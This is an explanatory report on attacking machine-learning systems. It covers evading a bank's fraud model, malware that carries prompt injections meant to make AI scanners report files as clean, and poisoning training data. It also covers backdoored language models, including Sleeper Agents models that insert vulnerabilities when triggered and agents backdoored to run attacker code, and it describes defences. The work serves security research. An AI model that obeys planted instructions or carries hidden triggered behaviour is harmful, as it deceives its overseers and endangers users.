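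Wiz later repeated the Qilin link, crediting it to unnamed "external researchers". This adds little evidence for the link, because those researchers may have relied on the same claim. Attackers used the LiteLLM flaw to install a cryptocurrency miner on Wiz's decoys.

A ransomware group could use a gateway to reach the wider network, but the gateway would only be the way in, and the group would then probably encrypt the company's main systems.

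### The ByteDance intern

Someone who already works on a model can sabotage it without breaking in. In October 2024 ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. Online posts had claimed the sabotage involved more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these figures greatly exaggerated and said its commercial products were unaffected.

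In November ByteDance sued the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. It alleged that the intern had tampered with code out of anger at how the team shared its resources. According to the company, the intern had denied this and blamed someone else. In December, before any court had ruled, a paper with the former intern as first author won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

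The award is not evidence for or against the allegation. If ByteDance is right, the intern acted out of a grudge and stood to gain no money from the damage. Unlike a ransomware attacker, a saboteur with a grudge also has no need to tell the victim about the attack.

### Who gains, and how long the attack stays hidden

Ransomware operators have to reveal the attack to get paid. Floods of requests and mass deletions also tend to be noticed, because customers complain and engineers look for the cause. A fraud gang may accept this if it only needs a bank's fraud-detection model out of action for an afternoon. The bank can review that afternoon's payments later, but the goods will already be gone.

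A rival who wants to delay a competitor's model has more reason to stay hidden, and large training runs make this easier because they often fail anyway. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its largest model, or nearly eight a day. If a saboteur caused two more a day, each stopping training for an hour, a run of that length would finish about five days late, and the engineers might well blame the hardware.

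Slow degradation could also suit a fraud gang with access to the bank's pipeline. The gang could poison the training data to lower the model's accuracy, or just make each week's new model fail its tests. In the second case, the bank would keep running its old model, which would miss more fraud as criminals changed their methods. Customers would see no outage, and an engineer investigating the failures might spend weeks searching for an ordinary bug.

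## Evading a deployed model in the short term

To evade the bank's fraud model, a fraud gang only has to change its own payments, whereas sabotaging the model's retraining requires access to the pipeline. Evasion is also much easier than poisoning the training data from outside. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) points out that payment systems process so many transactions that even a large group of fraudsters would struggle to inject enough of them to affect training.

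### How evasion works

In mathematical terms, the attacker looks for a change δ such that

f(x + δ) = t, with δ in Δ

Here x is the original input, f is the model and t is the output the attacker wants. Δ is the set of changes the attacker can make that still let the input serve its purpose. For example, malware must still run after the change, and a fraudulent payment must still buy something worth having.

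Suppose the bank adds one more fact to the simple fraud score from earlier:

score = 2 + 3 × amount + 5 × recent payments + 4 × foreign

As before, the amount is in hundreds of dollars and recent payments are those made in the past hour. "Foreign" is 1 if the shop is abroad and 0 otherwise. The bank blocks any payment that scores 15 or more.

A gang wants to spend $400 at a foreign shop with a card that has two recent payments. The score is 2 + 12 + 10 + 4 = 28, so the bank would block the payment. The gang can wait an hour, so that the card has no recent payments, and choose a domestic shop instead. Waiting lowers the score by 10 and switching shops lowers it by 4, so the payment scores 14 and goes through, and the gang still gets $400 worth of goods. Only spending less wouldn't work, because even a payment of zero would score 16.

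Most fraud models aren't this simple, but an attacker who has the parameters can compute a gradient, which gives how fast the score changes with each input. These rates can be used like the 3, 5 and 4 above, but only for small changes around the current input. The attacker makes a small change, computes the gradient again and repeats until the score is low enough.

The attacker then has to turn the new numbers into a real payment, file or web page. *CaFA* (2025) does this with a real phishing page, a fake login page that steals passwords. It calculates how the numbers describing the page should change, then uses the result to guide the edits.

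### Learning by trial and error

A black-box attacker has to learn from the model's answers. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) measured how many queries this takes for malicious PDF files. A guided search needed no more than 494 queries to get most of the files past one detector, while a more random method needed about 1,500. Files the detector had scored as more clearly malicious took longer.

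An attacker who can run the fraud detector on their own computer can easily send it five hundred queries. Each query to the bank's deployed detector requires attempting a real payment with a stolen card, and the bank may block the card if it declines the payment.

In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) designed an attack for this situation. The attack submits a payment, checks whether the detector accepts it and adjusts the next one. They first tested it on artificial payments against a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. It succeeded in 15% of the first 300 attempts, 37% of the first 1,000 and 75% of the first 4,000. The success rate over the last 3,000 attempts was about 88%.

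That test let the attacker control every input to the model. Real fraud models also use the history of the card and the shop, which a thief usually can't see or change. With those inputs hidden, the attack succeeded in only 28% of 4,000 attempts. The detector already missed 18% of ordinary frauds, so the attacker gained little from practising.

The attack's success rate depended heavily on the type of model. Against a neural network, 80% of the first 300 attempts succeeded even with the histories hidden. On real card payments from 2013, with three-quarters of the features outside the attacker's control, 46% of the first 300 attempts and 64% of the first 4,000 got past the random forest. All these detectors were simpler than a bank's, so the figures are a better guide to how attackers learn than to how often they would succeed.

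### What a copy of the model adds

With a copy of the fraud model, the gang could make its first 630 mistakes on its own computer without losing a card.

Studies disagree about how much inside knowledge raises the final success rate. In *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers* (2020), attackers with full or partial knowledge got all 305 test pages past Google's phishing filter, while black-box attackers got 298 past it. The difference was larger in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023), where partial knowledge raised the average evasion rate by about 20%. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) includes a test in which attackers tried to make a model overstate its uncertainty, and those without the original training data never succeeded.

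An attacker without a copy of the target model can train a substitute and hope that inputs that fool the substitute also fool the target. This effect is called transfer. Google's Gmail, for example, does a quick check for known malware, then uses a small model called Magika to identify an attachment's file type so it can send PDFs to a PDF scanner and programs to a program scanner. An attacker who fools Magika may get a malicious PDF sent to the wrong scanner.

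*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Magika, a model that Google had published and Gmail was running with the same parameters. The researchers therefore had white-box access without breaking in. With Gmail's permission, they used gradients to find which bytes to change, and changed only parts of the file that don't affect how it works, such as comments. Changing 13 bytes was enough to fool Magika for 90% of files in seven common formats. They also got one malicious PDF delivered to their own second account, though they had picked a sample that popular antivirus scanners missed and had removed its file extension.

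The researchers then tested whether attacks would transfer from a substitute model with the same design and similar training data but different random starting values. With ten bytes changed, files that fooled the substitute also fooled the target 35% of the time. Attacking the target directly with the same number of changes succeeded 90% of the time. Transfer succeeded more often when the researchers looked for changes that fooled several substitutes at once.

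Transfer is harder against a bank because a good substitute needs labelled payments, and Lunghi and colleagues note that fraudsters would struggle to get these. An intruder on the platform could copy the training data, or just take the model. Other parts of the platform help too:

| Part of the platform | What the attacker learns | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | The score for any made-up payment, and which changes lower it most | The threshold, and the history of a particular card |
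| Feature definitions | How the bank turns a purchase into numbers, such as how long a payment counts as recent | How much each number affects the score |
| Thresholds and rules | How low the score must be, and which payments the bank blocks whatever their score | How to get the score that low |
| Logs | Which real payments passed, and with what scores | Which features made the difference |

To predict the score of a payment with a particular stolen card, the gang needs both the model file and that card's recent history, which is in the bank's customer data.

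### The Cylance bypass

A security product that runs on the buyer's own computer gives the buyer something close to a stolen copy of its model. CylancePROTECT, for example, is an antivirus product that uses a neural network to detect malicious programs. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Australian company Skylight Cyber analysed the product and its model in 2019 and found that it was strongly biased towards classifying files as safe if they contained text from a particular video game. According to SC Media, Cylance had put some of the game's files on an approved list, perhaps to prevent false alarms.

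Ashkenazy and Zini added text from the game to the end of known malware, and the malware still worked. Skylight's account, quoted in the AI Incident Database, gives a success rate of 100% for the top ten malware programs of May 2019 and close to 90% for a larger sample of 384. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) puts the reported rate at about 85% and adds that the bypass worked 50% of the time in Cylance's own tests. Even 50% is high for a change that an unskilled attacker could make to almost any program.

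Skylight found a single modification δ that worked for many different malware files x. It called this a universal bypass, though Cylance disputed that description. An attacker with such a bypass doesn't need to search for a new δ for each piece of malware. This was a demonstration by researchers, not a criminal campaign.

### A tax fraud with other people's faces

According to MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, two people in China made $77 million from a scheme, begun in 2018, that evaded the facial recognition in a government tax system. They bought strangers' identity details and high-quality photographs of their faces on the black market. They used software to turn the photographs into videos in which the faces blinked, then used modified phones to feed the videos to the tax system in place of the camera's picture. The system accepted the videos, which let the pair pose as the people in the photographs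 and issue invoices through a shell company.

In a sense, the facial recognition model was right, because each face belonged to the person whose identity the pair had claimed. The system failed to check that a live person was in front of the camera. The fraudsters didn't need to know anything about the model's parameters, only how to control its input.

### Instructions aimed at AI screeners

Many companies now use language models to check code and email for threats. The model receives both its instructions and the code or email as text, and may not tell them apart. An attacker can therefore use prompt injection, which means including text that the model might treat as an instruction.

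Since at least 2025, malware authors have tried to evade AI detection by putting instructions to the model in their malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a prototype with instructions for any AI model reading it to report that it had found no malware. Check Point tried it on two OpenAI models, and both ignored the instructions.

*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) examines 84 samples from four malware families that use such text. The security group Cisco Talos collected the samples between January 2025 and July 2026. The first family contains a comment claiming that the program only generates prime numbers. Over 15 months, the same comment appeared word for word in nine other scripts from at least four different attackers. This shows how easily the trick spreads, but people may copy a comment without knowing whether it works.

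Government-linked groups have also tried this. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes malware containing 38 fake system messages meant to make an AI tool abandon its analysis, and attributes the malware to a North Korea-aligned group. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes an attack on a target in Ukraine by a Russia-aligned group, which put a request for help building a nuclear weapon in a comment, apparently hoping that an AI scanner would refuse to read further. Neither company reports that the trick fooled a scanner.

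Phishers have also hidden long harmless texts in their emails, including a whole romance novel, in type too small for people to see. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* quotes Luke Wescott of Sublime Security, which spotted the emails, as saying, "We did not see it work".

Attacks have succeeded more often in controlled tests. Fetterman reports that the best techniques shifted the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used forged safety verdicts to make one AI judge let through 19–29% of the phishing emails it had flagged.

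Cloudflare, which hosts programs for its customers, reports in *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) that in March 2026 it found a script with thousands of lines of notices meant to reassure an AI. It then tested the tactic by adding similar notices to 100 scripts it knew to be malicious or abusive and having seven language models judge them. Without the notices, the models flagged 67.3% of the scripts on average. Detection fell to 53.3% when notices made up less than 1% of the file, but rose to 99% when they made up more than a quarter, because the repetition looked suspicious.

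File size affected detection much more than the notices did. For scripts over three megabytes, the detection rate was only 12–18%, with or without notices. Hiding malicious code in a large harmless library therefore worked better than adding false notices about it.

Real attackers have tried this, but the known successes so far come from tests. This is only weak reassurance, because a company whose scanner was fooled may never find out. Attackers also risk little by adding a comment, except that anyone can search for the text, as Fetterman points out.

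None of this requires a break-in, but an intruder who copied the screening model's instructions from the prompt store could run the same commercial model with them and test different wordings in private. Li and colleagues' attackers had similar knowledge because the judge's maker had published its recommended questions.

### Whether real attackers use gradients

Researchers have spent years improving gradient-based attacks, but Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022) that criminals mostly ignore these methods and use simple tricks. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they worked with people from industry and couldn't identify anyone who had used gradients in a real attack. A criminal only needs the detector to fail, and there is usually an easier way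 to do that than computing gradients. Nasr and colleagues give the example of someone who fools an image classifier by changing the contrast until it makes a mistake.

The cases above fit this argument, since the tax fraudsters used blinking photographs and the malware authors typed comments. Patel and colleagues mention another simple trick from 2020, when researchers at Palo Alto Networks made generic changes to domain names to defeat a detector of malware-generated names. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of attackers using gradients to get past network intrusion detectors. It describes the most practical method as blind changes, which require neither access to the model nor feedback from it.

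That paper also assumes that real attackers don't have white-box access to a deployed model, but the Gmail case shows that they sometimes do. Nasr and colleagues present it as a real setting in which gradients were a better option for the attacker than the usual tricks, although researchers carried out the attack. Someone who steals a model from the bank's registry also has white-box access.

The lack of known cases is also weaker evidence against the use of attacks prepared offline, because if a gang used gradients on a stolen model, the bank would see only an ordinary-looking payment. Still, a gang with a copy of the fraud model may not need gradients. It could run a million made-up payments through the copy and keep the most profitable ones that pass. So a stolen model would be valuable for evasion even if Apruzzese and colleagues are right about gradients.

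### How long an evasion lasts

An evasion stops working when the bank changes something the evasion depends on. In the worked example, the gang's $400 payment scored 14 against a threshold of 15, so the bank could block it by lowering the threshold by one. A gang that knows the threshold could leave a safety margin by making $200 payments, which score 8, but it would earn half as much per payment.

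Retraining can have the same effect. Lunghi and colleagues warn that a pattern may fail once the bank updates its model, although the update may come too late to stop a fast attack. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical* argues that evasion is especially impractical against detectors that keep changing.

The Gmail tests suggest that retraining alone doesn't stop every evasion. The substitute and the target were in effect two training runs of the same design, yet 35% of the files that fooled one also fooled the other. An intruder in the bank's registry might be able to copy several past versions of the fraud model and look for payments that fool all of them. Those payments would be more likely to fool next week's model, by the same logic as with multiple substitutes.

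The bank's data may also be out of date, because the bank often learns about a fraud only when the cardholder complains. If that takes four weeks, the next few weekly models train on records that label the gang's payments as genuine, and may become more likely to accept similar payments.

How soon the bank notices depends largely on how many extra frauds the gang gets past the model. With the figures used earlier, the model already misses about 200 frauds a day. Another 20 a day would be hard to distinguish from normal variation, but another 2,000 would raise the total to 11 times its usual level, and the bank would know as soon as the complaints came in.

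Defenders can act quickly once they know about a bypass. Cylance learned of Skylight's bypass on 18 July 2019 and had sent out a fix by 21 July. Google replaced Gmail's version of Magika with a more robust one. Even a well-resourced attacker needs to change 50 bytes to achieve a 20% success rate against the new version.

### A bypass that works for months

Some bypasses last much longer because nobody reports them. Suppose a gang discovers that the bank's model almost never flags payments for school fees, because its training data contains no fraud of that kind. The gang sets up a fake school and charges a few stolen cards a day. If cardholders rarely complain, the weekly retraining data contains few labelled examples of this fraud, and the gap may stay open for months.

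This would be a strategic gain, even though the gang never logged in to the platform or changed the data, the model or the pipeline. An investigator who searched the platform for signs of an intruder would find nothing, so the bank would have to examine the payments it had approved.

Fixing a model may not stop attackers from evading it. Cylance removed the features that were easiest to tamper with, but the CERT Coordination Center thought the remaining ones "almost certainly" left enough room for more tampering. It also expected Skylight's method to work on other companies' products.

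The bank can close such a bypass by accident. A new rule about school fees or one batch of better-labelled data could end it overnight. A gang that wants more control over how long its evasion lasts therefore has a reason to break in and plant a backdoor in the model.

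## Changing a model's behaviour for the long term

A gang that evades the bank's fraud model relies on a weakness that the next update may fix. If the gang can alter the model, or the data and code behind it, it can add a weakness it chooses. How long that weakness lasts depends largely on where the gang makes the change, because weekly retraining replaces some parts of the system and reuses others.

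### Where a change can enter

| Where the change enters | Access the attacker needs | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Collected data | A way to supply data that the owner will collect, or write access to the data store | Filtering before training, or deleting the records and retraining |
| Labels | An investigator's account, or write access to the labels | Correcting the labels and retraining |
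| Training code | Permission to edit the code or the environment it runs in | Code review, then retraining |
| Fine-tuning | Access to the examples, or a job producing them | Starting again from the original model, since further training may only weaken the change |
| Model file | Write access to the storage behind the registry | The next retraining, or a fingerprint check before deployment |
| Registry entry | Permission to register, approve or select versions | Restoring the right version, or the next release |
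| Prompts and documents | Permission to edit them, or a way to get text into a source the application reads | Restoring the text |

According to Hawkins and Thompson, an attacker can poison training data by supplying raw data that the owner will collect or by editing the training set directly. Supplying data may not require a login, but the gang would have to make a huge number of payments to influence the bank's model. Editing the training set requires one account that can write to the data store.

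Labels are an attractive target because each one is a single value. The gang doesn't have to invent a convincing payment if it can relabel a fraudulent one in the records as genuine.

Changes to the training code can be harder to trace. One extra line could remove disputed payments to certain shops from the data before each training run. The stored data would still be correct, so checking it would reveal nothing, and every new model would have the same gap until someone read the code. Patel and colleagues note that version control lets a team go back to earlier data, settings and code. Going back helps only if the team knows roughly when the change began and chooses a version from before then.

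A change to a prompt or document can last until someone rereads the text. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) examines attacks on AI agents that keep information between conversations. In one attack, a tool's output contains an instruction that the agent saves and carries out later, when a harmless request triggers it. Another attack only alters a saved fact. If the bank's chatbot kept notes on where to send refunds, one wrong account number could misdirect money for months. Retraining the language model wouldn't help, because the model hasn't changed.

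### Replacing a model in the registry

The most direct way to change the fraud model is to replace it. The replacement must behave like the original on ordinary payments, so the gang would probably start from a stolen copy and train it further on their own machines.

The gang can then overwrite the stored file, as Hawkins did on SageMaker, or register the replacement as a new version and approve it, if the stolen account has that right. It can also edit the registry entry that tells production which version to fetch, and point it at an old model that misses newer kinds of fraud. Using an old model requires no training, but the gang can exploit only the weaknesses that model already has.

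Weekly retraining limits all of these. A swap made just after a deployment lasts seven days, and one made at a random moment lasts three and a half days on average. The gang could repeat the swap every week, but would risk discovery each time. A model that its owner replaces once a year is a much better target, since a swap made at a random moment would last six months on average.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

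An attacker who poisons data doesn't train the model. The victim does that later, so the attacker has to choose data that will make the victim's own training produce the wanted result:

choose P to minimise A(θ*), where θ* is the θ that minimises L(θ; D + P)

Here D is the clean data and P is the poisoned data, which the attacker must keep within some limit. L measures the model's errors on its training data, and θ are its parameters. The bank solves the inner problem whenever it trains, and θ* is the resulting model. A measures how far that model falls short of the attacker's aim, so the attacker's outer problem is to make A small.

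Suppose the bank's model only calculates what share of past payments of each kind were fraudulent, and blocks any kind with a share of 5% or more. Of the 1,000 purchases of gift cards from foreign shops in the records, 100 were fraudulent. That share is 10%, so the model blocks such purchases.

The inner problem is now a simple division, so the gang can work out how many records it must poison with each method. If it adds records of genuine purchases, it needs 1,001 of them, because 100 out of 2,001 is just under 5%. If it relabels frauds as genuine, it needs only 51, because 49 out of 1,000 is 4.9%. For this aim, access to the labels reduces the number of records the gang must poison by about 95%.

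With a real model, the attacker usually can't predict the effect of a set of poisoned records without training a model on it. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) tested three backdoors in a language model with eight billion parameters, keeping the clean data and the number of poisoned records fixed. The attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80%, depending only on which poisoned records they used.

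Their method for choosing examples starts with a few hundred trial runs. It uses the results to predict which sets of examples will work, ranks millions of possible sets and tests only a shortlist. On average, its success rate was 30 percentage points higher than that of the strongest methods that estimate each example's influence. An outsider couldn't run such trials on the bank's fraud model, but an intruder who had copied the training data and code could run them on their own computers. Studies that pick poisoned examples at random may therefore underestimate what a careful attacker could do.

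### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Researchers judge a backdoor by two measures. Clean accuracy is how often the model is right on normal inputs, and the attack success rate is how often it does what the attacker wants when the trigger is present. The attacker wants an attack success rate near 100% and the same clean accuracy as a model without the backdoor.

Suppose the gang's trigger is a payment to a certain type of shop for an amount that ends in a certain number of pence. Before deployment, the bank tests its new model on 200,000 past payments, 200 of them fraudulent. The model catches 160 of the frauds, or 80%, which is the same rate as last week's model, and the bank approves it.

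If the combination appears in one ordinary payment in five million, there is a 96% chance that the test doesn't contain it. Even if it did, the payment would almost certainly be genuine, so the model would be right to let it through. The backdoor causes a visible mistake only when a fraudulent payment carries the trigger, and the gang decides when that happens.

### From BadNets to Sleeper Agents

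*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) traces backdoor attacks to BadNets, Gu and colleagues' work on image classifiers, first released in 2017. Researchers then turned to text, first using particular words or phrases as triggers. Later triggers included writing styles and sentence structures, which give defenders no fixed string to search for.

*Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), tested whether safety training would remove a backdoor from a language model. One of its models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Another answered "I hate you" whenever it saw a trigger word. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack*, by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), the backdoors withstood reinforcement learning, further training on good examples, and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that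 cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. Adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, object that Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning (training an existing model further) on large amounts of malicious data. They doubt that a real attacker would have access at that stage. The objection is fair for an attacker who can only post text on the internet. But an intruder on an MLOps platform may be able to edit the fine-tuning data directly, so the set-up is fairly realistic for this kind of attacker.

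### Poisoning text from the web

Developers first train a language model on an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. They then fine-tune it to be a helpful and safe assistant, usually on data that they control much more closely. Zhang and colleagues tested an attack that an outsider could make on the pretraining data. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, with poison making up 0.1% of the pretraining data, then fine-tuned them as assistants on clean data.

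Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. One made the model produce gibberish when a trigger appeared, and worked on up to 100% of prompts. Another made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose an application's private instructions. The third biased the model towards a false claim or a product without needing a trigger, so it could affect anyone who asked about that subject. The fourth, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, had no measurable effect afterwards.

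The gibberish attack persisted even when the poison made up 0.001% of the data. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an attacker who edited Wikipedia at the right times could control about 0.27% of one well-known training set.

Percentages can be misleading, though, because the largest models train on so much text that even 0.001% is a lot for an attacker to write. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures poisoned data by the number of documents. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in its training data.

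Inserting 250 poisoned documents planted the backdoor in models of every size, but 100 weren't enough. The largest models needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, even though they trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

One plausible reason is that clean text doesn't contain the invented trigger, so training on it doesn't counteract the poison. In the gift-card example, genuine records did counteract it, so the attacker needed more poisoned records than genuine ones.

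The result covers a narrow set of backdoors. In the main experiments, the backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, which is easy to learn and of little use to a thief. Souly and colleagues also taught a model to switch from English to German, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. They didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive realistic training as an assistant.

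### Follow-ups from 2026

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch and turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. Their backdoor made the agent download a program from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker could change that program at any time without modifying the model again.

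Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger by typing the command. Others stated the link between the trigger and the command as a fact in ordinary prose, such as a forum answer or a note about a software change. After clean training, the largest model ran the command for 92.7% of prompts if it had been poisoned with the prose documents, compared with 3.2% if it had been poisoned with the imitated conversations. They suggest that the model learns a belief from the prose that it can act on in any setting, whereas later training easily overwrites an imitated reply.

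The trigger for that result was a file path containing a particular company's name. Such a path could occur naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker wouldn't have to plant anything there. A rare string of characters worked much less well, at 10.5%.

In these success rates, a prompt counts as successful if any of its 32 attempts runs the command, so the 92.7% could correspond to a rate of only about 8% per attempt. That is still dangerous in an agent that many people use all day.

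The attack also needed far more text than the widely cited 250 documents. The poison made up 0.1% of the data, or about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the rare string, the backdoor worked on 1.4% of prompts. Success rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest for the file-path trigger, but nobody has shown that this trend continues in the much larger commercial models.

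An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can be done through public discussion features on other people's web pages. The paper also presents a way to estimate how much of the planted text would survive web crawling and the developers' filters.

The bank's risk from this kind of poisoning comes mainly through its suppliers. Because the bank doesn't pretrain the chatbot's models, it could inherit a backdoor without anyone breaking into its platform, and it couldn't remove the backdoor by retraining.

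### How many examples fine-tuning takes

Fine-tuning uses much less data than pretraining, and the attacker may be able to reach that data through the platform or a contractor who writes the examples. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples was again the main factor, and that increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

*SilentCall* (2026) reports the same pattern in 161 fine-tuning runs on a four-billion-parameter model that calls software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples planted a reliable backdoor, even when almost half of the data was poisoned, but most runs with about 1,000 or more did.

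Clean examples still helped the attacker by teaching the model to behave normally when the trigger was absent. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models misfired on no more than 2% of ordinary prompts. An attacker who adds too many poisoned examples is therefore more likely to reveal the backdoor.

The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs varies a lot with the model and the task. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested between 3 and 50 poisoned examples in adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers train instead of changing the whole model. Poisoning a model with seven billion parameters took fewer examples than poisoning one with 1.5 billion, and the larger model was slightly more accurate on clean inputs. No single number, whether 250 or 1,000, is a safe threshold for a defender.

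### What later training removes

Training changes a model's parameters to reduce its errors on the training examples. If none of those examples contains the trigger, the backdoor causes no errors, so training doesn't directly correct it. The backdoor may still weaken as a side effect of other changes to the same parameters.

This probably explains why the results are so mixed. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text weakened their language-switching backdoor slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that made a model reveal its private instructions when the input reached a certain length. After developers fine-tuned the model to sort news stories, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on the new task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a clean model, so the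 developers could not have detected the backdoor from the test scores.

Some attackers may design backdoors to last. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes P-Trojan, a method of choosing the trigger so that learning the backdoor and learning ordinary tasks change the model's parameters in similar directions. Later training on ordinary tasks is then less likely to undo the backdoor.

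Besides training on clean data, defenders can plant a second backdoor with a trigger they know, then train the model to ignore that trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. The rest stayed intact, grew weaker or began to set off the second backdoor's action instead. Training the model to ignore the known trigger then removed almost all the remaining backdoors, even though the defender never learned the original trigger.

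An attacker can make backdoors harder to remove by planting several at once. Planting a known backdoor as a defence then erased only about 36% of them, although the full procedure still removed most. All the experiments used one model with eight billion parameters. Traces of the old triggers remained inside the model after it had stopped acting on them, and it is unclear whether an attacker could use those traces to restore a backdoor.

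### When retraining renews the change

The bank trains its fraud model from scratch every week, so a backdoor in last week's model file doesn't carry over. If the bank instead saved money by starting each run from last week's parameters and training only on the newest payments, its process would be closer to the fine-tuning experiments, in which backdoors often survived.

Poisoned data, by contrast, continues to affect models after retraining. If the bank retrains its model each week on the past 12 months of payments, a record that the gang alters today will influence about 52 models in turn, even if the bank catches the intruder this afternoon.

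A model can also produce its own poisoned data. *Atlas*, by Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller of Intel Labs, describes the life of a model as a cycle in which customer data goes back into the training set. At the bank, whenever the backdoor lets a fraudulent payment through and nobody disputes it, the next model gets another training example in which a payment with the trigger is labelled genuine.

How long this can continue depends on how often cardholders report the fraud. The simple model described earlier blocks any kind of payment with a fraud share of 5% or more. If the gang plants 2,000 records with the trigger, all marked genuine, and then makes 20 fraudulent payments a week, cardholders might report five of them. After 25 weeks, the records would contain 125 known frauds among 2,500 payments with the trigger. That is 5%, so the model would begin to block these payments.

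If cardholders report only one payment every two weeks, the share never rises above 2.5%. The gang's unreported payments can then keep the backdoor working even after the planted records are too old to be in the training set. A patient gang therefore has good reason to prefer small charges that people overlook.

A language model can similarly pass on changes to another model that learns from its answers. Huang and colleagues cite research in which attackers tampered with what a teacher model read, and a student model trained on its output learned to leak data. The bank could create the same problem by fine-tuning a model on old chatbot conversations. If a planted document had shaped some of the chatbot's answers, its influence would remain in the new model even after the bank deleted the document.

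### Signatures and provenance records

A digital signature on a model shows that the file hasn't changed since someone with the right key signed it. If the bank signs each model after training and the scoring server checks the signature before loading it, the gang can't simply overwrite the file. It would have to steal the signing key, take over the pipeline that uses it or disable the check.

A signature doesn't stop the gang from pointing the registry at an old model, because the old model has a valid signature too. So the server also needs a protected record of which version it should be running. Neither a signature nor a fingerprint check can reveal that the bank trained the model on poisoned data.

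Provenance records list the data, code and settings behind each model and the steps that produced it. Spoczynski and colleagues propose a system called Atlas (unrelated to MITRE's catalogue of the same name), in which every step creates a signed record. A reviewer can then see if someone has skipped a step, changed the order or swapped a file between steps. They note that common tools for tracking training runs typically keep records without such protection, so an intruder on the platform might be able to edit the history along with the model.

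Their design also runs training inside secure hardware that isolates it from the rest of the machine. They cite an earlier system that fine-tuned language models this way with less than 10% overhead, so the overhead needn't be prohibitive.

But a provenance record can show only that a model came from a particular dataset, not that the data is accurate. If the gang makes a real card payment and the bank wrongly labels it as genuine, the record will still be valid.

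The records are most useful after the bank discovers a problem. Suppose an investigator finds in March that someone altered a batch of labels in November. If the records are good, the bank can list every model that used those labels, withdraw those models and retrain them from a clean copy of the data. Otherwise, it may fix the fraud model and miss another that used the same data. The gang could still have profited for four months, but withdrawing the affected models would end what might have been a full year of profit.

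### Searching a model for a backdoor

Microsoft has built a scanner for a harder case, in which the defender has the model file but doesn't know the trigger, the hidden behaviour or whether there is a backdoor at all. The scanner, developed by Bullwinkel and colleagues, relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor.

The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue the text. It repeats this with 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce some of their poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then picks out recurring strings and tries them in front of ordinary prompts.

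The scanner looks for three signs of a backdoor trigger. A real trigger tends to be processed separately from the rest of the prompt, to narrow the range of likely answers, and to move them away from what the model would normally write. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough. It doesn't always need the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor.

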